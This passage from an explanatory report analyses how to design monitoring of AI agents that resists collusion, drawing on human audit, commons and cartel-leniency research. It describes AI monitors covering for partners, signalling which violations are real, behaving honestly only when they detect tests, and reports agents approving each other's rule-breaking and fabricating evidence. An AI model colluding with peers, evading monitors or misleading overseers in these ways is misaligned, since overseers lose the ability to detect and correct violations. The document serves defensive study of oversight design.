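The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated factories got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work only in combination. Without repeat readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would keep inventing numbers. Some false reporting remained even with all four changes, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

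Fees may not influence an AI monitor, but whoever chooses monitors can still make monitoring more lenient by replacing those that report problems, even if no monitor changes its behaviour or agrees to anything. Suppose half of the available monitors are strict and half are lenient, and the team that runs an agent replaces any monitor that reports it. Each week, each strict monitor has an even chance of finding something to report, and the lenient ones never report. On average, the team then replaces half of the strict monitors each week, and only half of the replacements are strict. The share of strict monitors therefore falls by a quarter each week, from 50% to about 16% after four weeks.

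For this reason, Idowu and colleagues, who mapped human measures against collusion onto AI systems in January 2026, recommend separating oversight from operation. For example, the team that trains agents to perform well should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion or triggering a sanction.

### Rotation and anonymity

Rewarding monitors centrally doesn't stop two agents from exchanging favours. In the earlier example of two agents that swap roles every round, a monitor does better by staying silent and giving up its 5-point reward if it expects a little over two more rounds with its partner.

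Suppose the company instead draws each agent's monitor at random from the other four every round. A partner that owes a favour now checks the agent in only one round in four, so the favour is worth an average of 4 × 1/4 = 1 point a round. Staying silent benefits the agent only if it expects more than five further rounds. In a group of 101 agents, the favour is worth an average of 0.04 points a round, so the agent would have to expect more than 125 further rounds.

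But rotation doesn't help if the whole group overlooks violations, because an agent then gains 4 points in every round, whichever monitor it draws. If a single report would end this for everyone, an agent benefits from staying silent when it expects more than 1.25 further rounds, a lower threshold than with a fixed partner. Monitors can carry the habit of overlooking violations to new partners, as agents did in Cahyono's experiment, so a company that rotates monitors should probably also clear their memories, though this would erase what they had learned about honest work.

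Gujarat's audit rules already required a form of rotation, since a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. This did not prevent false reports, because the next factory could also choose its auditor and would value a lenient one. Regulators who spend years with an industry can also come to see things its way, which gives governments another reason to rotate their staff. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions, partners and oversight settings in AI systems, but report no experiment testing how well this works.

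Anonymity makes favours harder to use. If an agent knows that its partner is on duty, it can violate in that round and comply in all the others. If it doesn't know, it has to risk drawing one of the three honest monitors. With a gain of 4 and a sanction of 20, the honest monitors deter it if they check with a probability of at least

4 / (0.75 × 20) = 0.27,

compared with 0.2 when all four are honest. With two silent partners among the four, the figure is 0.4.

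Hiding the checked agent's identity from the monitor could also reduce leniency that arises without any agreement between them. In the peer-preservation experiments, models gave more protection to peers they had worked well with. A monitor could also report only the facts, such as the hours an agent used, and leave a separate program to apply the penalty. The monitor would then have less reason to consider how the verdict will affect the peer.

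Neither kind of anonymity is easy to maintain in a small group. An agent's tasks and writing style may identify it, and a colluding partner can identify itself with a signal. Anonymity also seems to conflict with graduated sanctions and with reputations for accurate reporting, which both require lasting identities. A company can have both anonymity and lasting identities if it changes the names that agents show their peers and keeps a private register linking those names to permanent ones. When the agents have many owners, a trusted party would need to hold that register.

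### Monitors built on different models

A company can also use several monitors, so that one bribed or mistaken monitor can't hide a violation. Suppose each of three monitors has a 20% chance of being compromised. A compromised monitor stays silent, while an uncompromised one reports every violation it checks. If the monitors are compromised independently, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one cause compromises all three together, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single monitor.

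The benefit also depends on how many reports the company requires. The last column assumes that each monitor independently accuses 5% of innocent agents.

| Rule for acting | Violation missed, independent monitors | Violation missed, fully correlated monitors | Innocent agent accused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor reports | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| At least one of three reports | 0.8% | 20% | 14.3% |
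| At least two of three report | 10.4% | 20% | 0.7% |

Acting on any single report catches the most violations but nearly triples false accusations. Requiring two reports protects innocent agents much better but only halves the share of violations missed.

Real monitors fall somewhere between full independence and full correlation. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues compared had an error correlation of 0.56. In the simplest model with that correlation, a common cause decides all three outcomes 56% of the time, and they are independent otherwise. All three monitors then fail with a probability of

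0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.008 = 0.116,

more than 14 times the figure for independent monitors. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation comes from mistakes in judging which of two answers is better, and bribes may spread between monitors differently from mistakes.

Small changes to one model provide little independence. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random starting conditions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same group. The second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

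A group of similar monitors can also outvote better ones. On one test set, the majority of judges was wrong on 319 items, and removing a single cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 150 of those verdicts. This illustrates why a company shouldn't count five copies of one model as five votes, although the figure of 150 doesn't account for any correct verdicts that the removal would have made wrong.

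Using monitors from different model families is better than using copies, but the gain can be disappointing. The nine judges from seven families that Kohli tested did no better as a panel than the best judge among them:

| Test set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the panel's votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) likewise found that, for monitors that look for deliberate faults in code, individual skill mattered and mixing model lineages brought no measurable benefit.

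A second monitor can still help, because a company may not know in advance which judge is best, and the best judge may be the one that a peer has bribed. But these results suggest choosing capable monitors first and adding a different model mainly as insurance. Human reviewers may add more variety than another model. On the same measure of independence, Kohli found scores of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

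Diversity might also make collusion less likely. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less. But in most of Cahyono's runs, mutual approval came back even when the new partner ran on a different model.

Different models can also become dependent on one another through what they read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

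Several monitors could confirm a false clearance if each reads the others' verdicts. Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent commits to an answer before seeing the others', and changing the order in which agents contribute. Both take little compute compared with running another model, but neither corrects an error that the monitors share from the start.

### Testing monitors with planted violations

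The designs described so far give monitors fewer reasons to stay silent. The company can test whether monitors report violations by planting one itself.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, working paper 2010, journal article 2012) explains how such tests can also motivate a monitor. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills each night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting missing money, he can claim that some is missing without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports that the cash matches the bills. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

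In the running example, suppose the company plants a violation in a tenth of the logs. It pays the monitor 20 points for reporting a planted violation and 2.22 points for correctly clearing an honest log. Checking a log costs the monitor 1 point.

| What the monitor does | Expected payment | After the cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks and reports truthfully | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 4 | 3 |
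| Clears every log unread | 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 | 2 |
| Reports every log unread | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 2 |

Planted violations avoid the cycle of the inspection game because they give the monitor something to find even when every agent complies. But if they are rare, the reward for finding each one must be large. With plants in 1% of logs, it would have to be 200 points to give the monitor the same incentive.

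The company must also investigate reports of violations that it didn't plant. If it treated every such report as a mistake, the monitor would lose pay for catching a real thief.

Organisations already test people this way. Rahman describes American airport inspectors who see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and police departments that dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. The closest test among AI agents is Cahyono's experiment, in which agents almost never accepted planted faults once they could read the full log.

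A few planted violations are enough to expose a very lenient monitor. A monitor that hides half of all violations at random will leave at least one of five planted violations unreported with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. If it hides only a tenth, the probability is 0.41, and the company would need to plant 29 violations to catch it 95% of the time. An honest monitor that misses a tenth by mistake would fail equally often, so a failed test doesn't show whether the monitor is hiding violations deliberately, but the company still learns that some are getting past it.

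A monitor that protects only one partner is harder to catch. To test for this, the company has to plant violations under the names of specific agents. If it spreads them evenly over four agents, it needs 20 planted violations to test the monitor five times on the agent the monitor favours. The company must also cancel any sanctions that follow, or it will punish agents for violations they didn't commit.

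The most serious weakness is that the partner can tell the monitor which violations are real. The monitor then reports all five planted violations, hides every violation its partner committed, and gets a perfect score. Rahman acknowledges a similar problem with a contract in which the principal secretly asks a worker to shirk. The contract breaks down if the worker tells the monitor about the instruction. Adding a second worker makes it possible to design payments that withstand such collusion.

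A company can also replay old logs. If it discovers that a monitor cleared a violation, it can later present a copy of the log, including any signal the log contained. A monitor that relies on the signal would clear the copy too. This fails if the signal changes with the date, and nobody seems to have tried it. The company also has to make planted logs look like ordinary work, since a monitor that recognises tests could report honestly during them and clear violations the rest of the time. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by telling an agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is monitoring it, with everything else the same.

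### Making colluders distrust each other

Competition authorities have had some success in turning colluders against one another through leniency programmes, under which the first cartel member to confess escapes the fine that the others must pay. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

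Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents. The first agent to report a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs would receive immunity, and later confessions would earn less. Dedicated whistleblower agents could watch for collusion without competing for the resource themselves. The difficulties they list are substantial:

- An agent may make false confessions that implicate a rival, and its account of a collusive arrangement may be much harder to verify than an email or a bank record.
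- Two agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.
- Former partners may refuse to work with an agent that has confessed.
- An agent that can restart under a new identity has less to fear from a partner's confession.
- An agent that slipped into collusion without recognising it has nothing to confess.

The last difficulty applies to many pairs in the mutual-approval experiments. In those pairs, each agent had separately decided to ignore the rule, so there was no agreement that either could betray.

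Leniency works best against explicit deals, but colluders can make those deals binding. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for a client that pays two cloud-computing companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. If both return the same wrong answer, the client may not notice. The paper's solution uses smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out automatically under agreed conditions.

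The same logic would work for two monitors that check the same log. Suppose each monitor deposits 10 points with the company, and the agent they are checking offers each of them 5 points to stay silent. If their verdicts differ, a referee examines the log, and the monitor that lied loses its deposit to the other. A monitor that accepts the bribe earns 5 points, while one that reports when the other stays silent earns 10. Each therefore expects the other to report.

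The monitors could restore trust in each other with a secret contract of their own. Each deposits 15 points and loses them if it reports the violation. Reporting then earns 10 − 15 = −5, so both stay silent.

Dong and colleagues answer this with a third agreement, the Traitor's contract. It lets one monitor tell the company about the deal and then stay silent in its official verdict, as it promised its partner. Because the monitor kept to the terms, the secret contract can't penalise it. The company returns the monitor's deposit and gives it a reward, which in this example is its partner's 10 points.

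| Contracts in force | Stays silent | Reports the violation openly | Stays silent but reveals the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits | 5 | 10 | – |
| Deposits and secret contract | 5 | −5 | – |
| Deposits, secret contract and Traitor's contract | 5 | −5 | 15 |

If two monitors agreed to collude, each would do best by revealing the deal, so neither should propose one. Only one monitor can be forgiven, and a false claim of collusion brings a penalty. Dong and colleagues proved that honesty is the only equilibrium in their version of this game, and they ran the contracts on the Ethereum blockchain for less than $1 each. The client's main cost is paying for the same work twice.

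The proof assumes that both parties are rational and that a trusted referee can settle disputes. The agents in Cahyono's experiment kept approving each other's work after a penalty had cancelled the benefit, so they might ignore a traitor's reward as well. Honest monitors can also disagree on a verdict, whereas two honest companies doing the same calculation get the same answer. If two honest monitors each err on 8% of logs with an error correlation of 0.56, exactly one of them is wrong on about 6.5% of logs and loses its deposit for an honest mistake. That might discourage honest monitors from taking the job, or teach them to give the verdict they expect from the other monitor.

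### Records, appeals and official guidance

An independent verdict is of little use if the agents can change the evidence or if nobody can correct a mistake. Public bodies have begun to address both problems. In guidance written for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026, Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet under no common authority.

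Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a system keep a log that reveals any later alteration. Such logs commonly give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. Each organisation also signs the records of its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the signer to that account but doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

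Such a log can't make a monitor honest. If a monitor writes "no violation" after seeing an agent take 30 hours of computing time, the log preserves the false verdict. The log is much more useful if the system that supplies the computing time records the usage itself, because a later audit can then compare the usage with the verdict. The governance graph described earlier also kept its log outside the agents' control, though that experiment didn't measure what the log added.

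Records must also identify the right agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a permanent identity linked to a named person or organisation. Without this, a company that finds a false clearance may know which model produced it but not which of twenty copies. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, also calls for standard agent identities, tests for collusion, continuous monitoring and incident reports.

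An agent or its owner should be able to appeal to a person who has no stake in the verdict, but people can review only so many cases. If 10,000 agents each receive one verdict a day and appeal 5% of them, reviewing the 500 appeals at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, or the working day of about ten people. Reviewers who handle too many cases tend to approve whatever the system proposes. Reid and colleagues advise capping reviewers' workload, leaving minor and reversible decisions to automatic rules, and planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

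Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its actions. A company can refund a fine after a successful appeal, but it may not be able to repair the damage from deleting an agent's work. It makes sense to delay penalties that may be irreversible until the appeal is over, and to suspend the agent in the meantime if waiting is dangerous.

None of this helps much if the organisation in charge benefits from the collusion. For example, sellers earn more when their agents settle on high prices, at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want common rules that require every participant to monitor its agents, and a marketplace that looks for suspicious patterns across all of them. On the open internet, there may be nobody to impose such rules.

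### Insiders and outsiders

Most of these designs separate monitors from the agents they check, but the monitors Ostrom studied worked well partly because they belonged to the group they monitored or answered to it.

Outside monitors lack several advantages that peers have. The farmer waiting for water in Valencia watched his neighbour at no extra cost, whereas auditors under the reformed system in Gujarat received almost twice the usual fee, and engineers had to repeat the readings. Peers may know whether a job needs 30 hours, while an outsider sees only that the agent asked for them. Peers also lose something when a violation goes unreported, so they have a reason to report it.

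That loss is a weak safeguard, though, because a thief can compensate an insider with a share of what it stole. Insiders report reliably only when they would lose more by staying silent than a colluding partner can offer them.

A good monitor answers to those whom a violation harms and is independent of those who might commit one. By contrast, the guards of Dhulikhel's overused forest answered to local authorities instead of the users, and Gujarat's auditors answered to the factories they were checking. Good monitors are fairly easy to arrange for pollution, because most of the people who breathe the air don't own the factories. In mutual monitoring, every agent is both a possible victim and a possible violator, so the two groups can't be fully separated.

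Peers and outsiders can do different parts of the job. In Valencia, neighbours watched for violations and syndics from other canals judged them. A group of agents could leave detection to peers and have an outside verifier judge the reports, as Ye and Steinhardt did in their simulations. Random rechecks by outsiders could then catch violations that peers choose not to report. If outsiders recheck a random fifth of all logs and two colluding agents hide one violation a day, the pair has a 33% chance of going undetected for five days and an 11% chance of going undetected for ten.

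If five agents each face a check one round in five, the group needs one check a round, which takes 1 point, or 2.5% of the 40 points it produces. Using three monitors for each check and rechecking a fifth of the logs raises this to 3.2 points, or 8%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how badly the group would do if violations spread. In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, heavy monitoring of honest members emptied the common pool.

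Some of the designs also interfere with each other. A monitor that checks a different peer every day doesn't learn what any one peer's work normally looks like. Restricting messages to prevent secret deals can stop a whistleblower from warning the group and make honest cooperation harder. Idowu and colleagues mostly consider each measure separately and leave these interactions for future research.

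The best balance probably depends on how hard the violation is to recognise. If a usage meter can record it, the company gains little from asking a peer to judge it. An exaggerated request is harder to judge without knowing the work, and the agents with that knowledge are often the ones that will later benefit from the same leniency.
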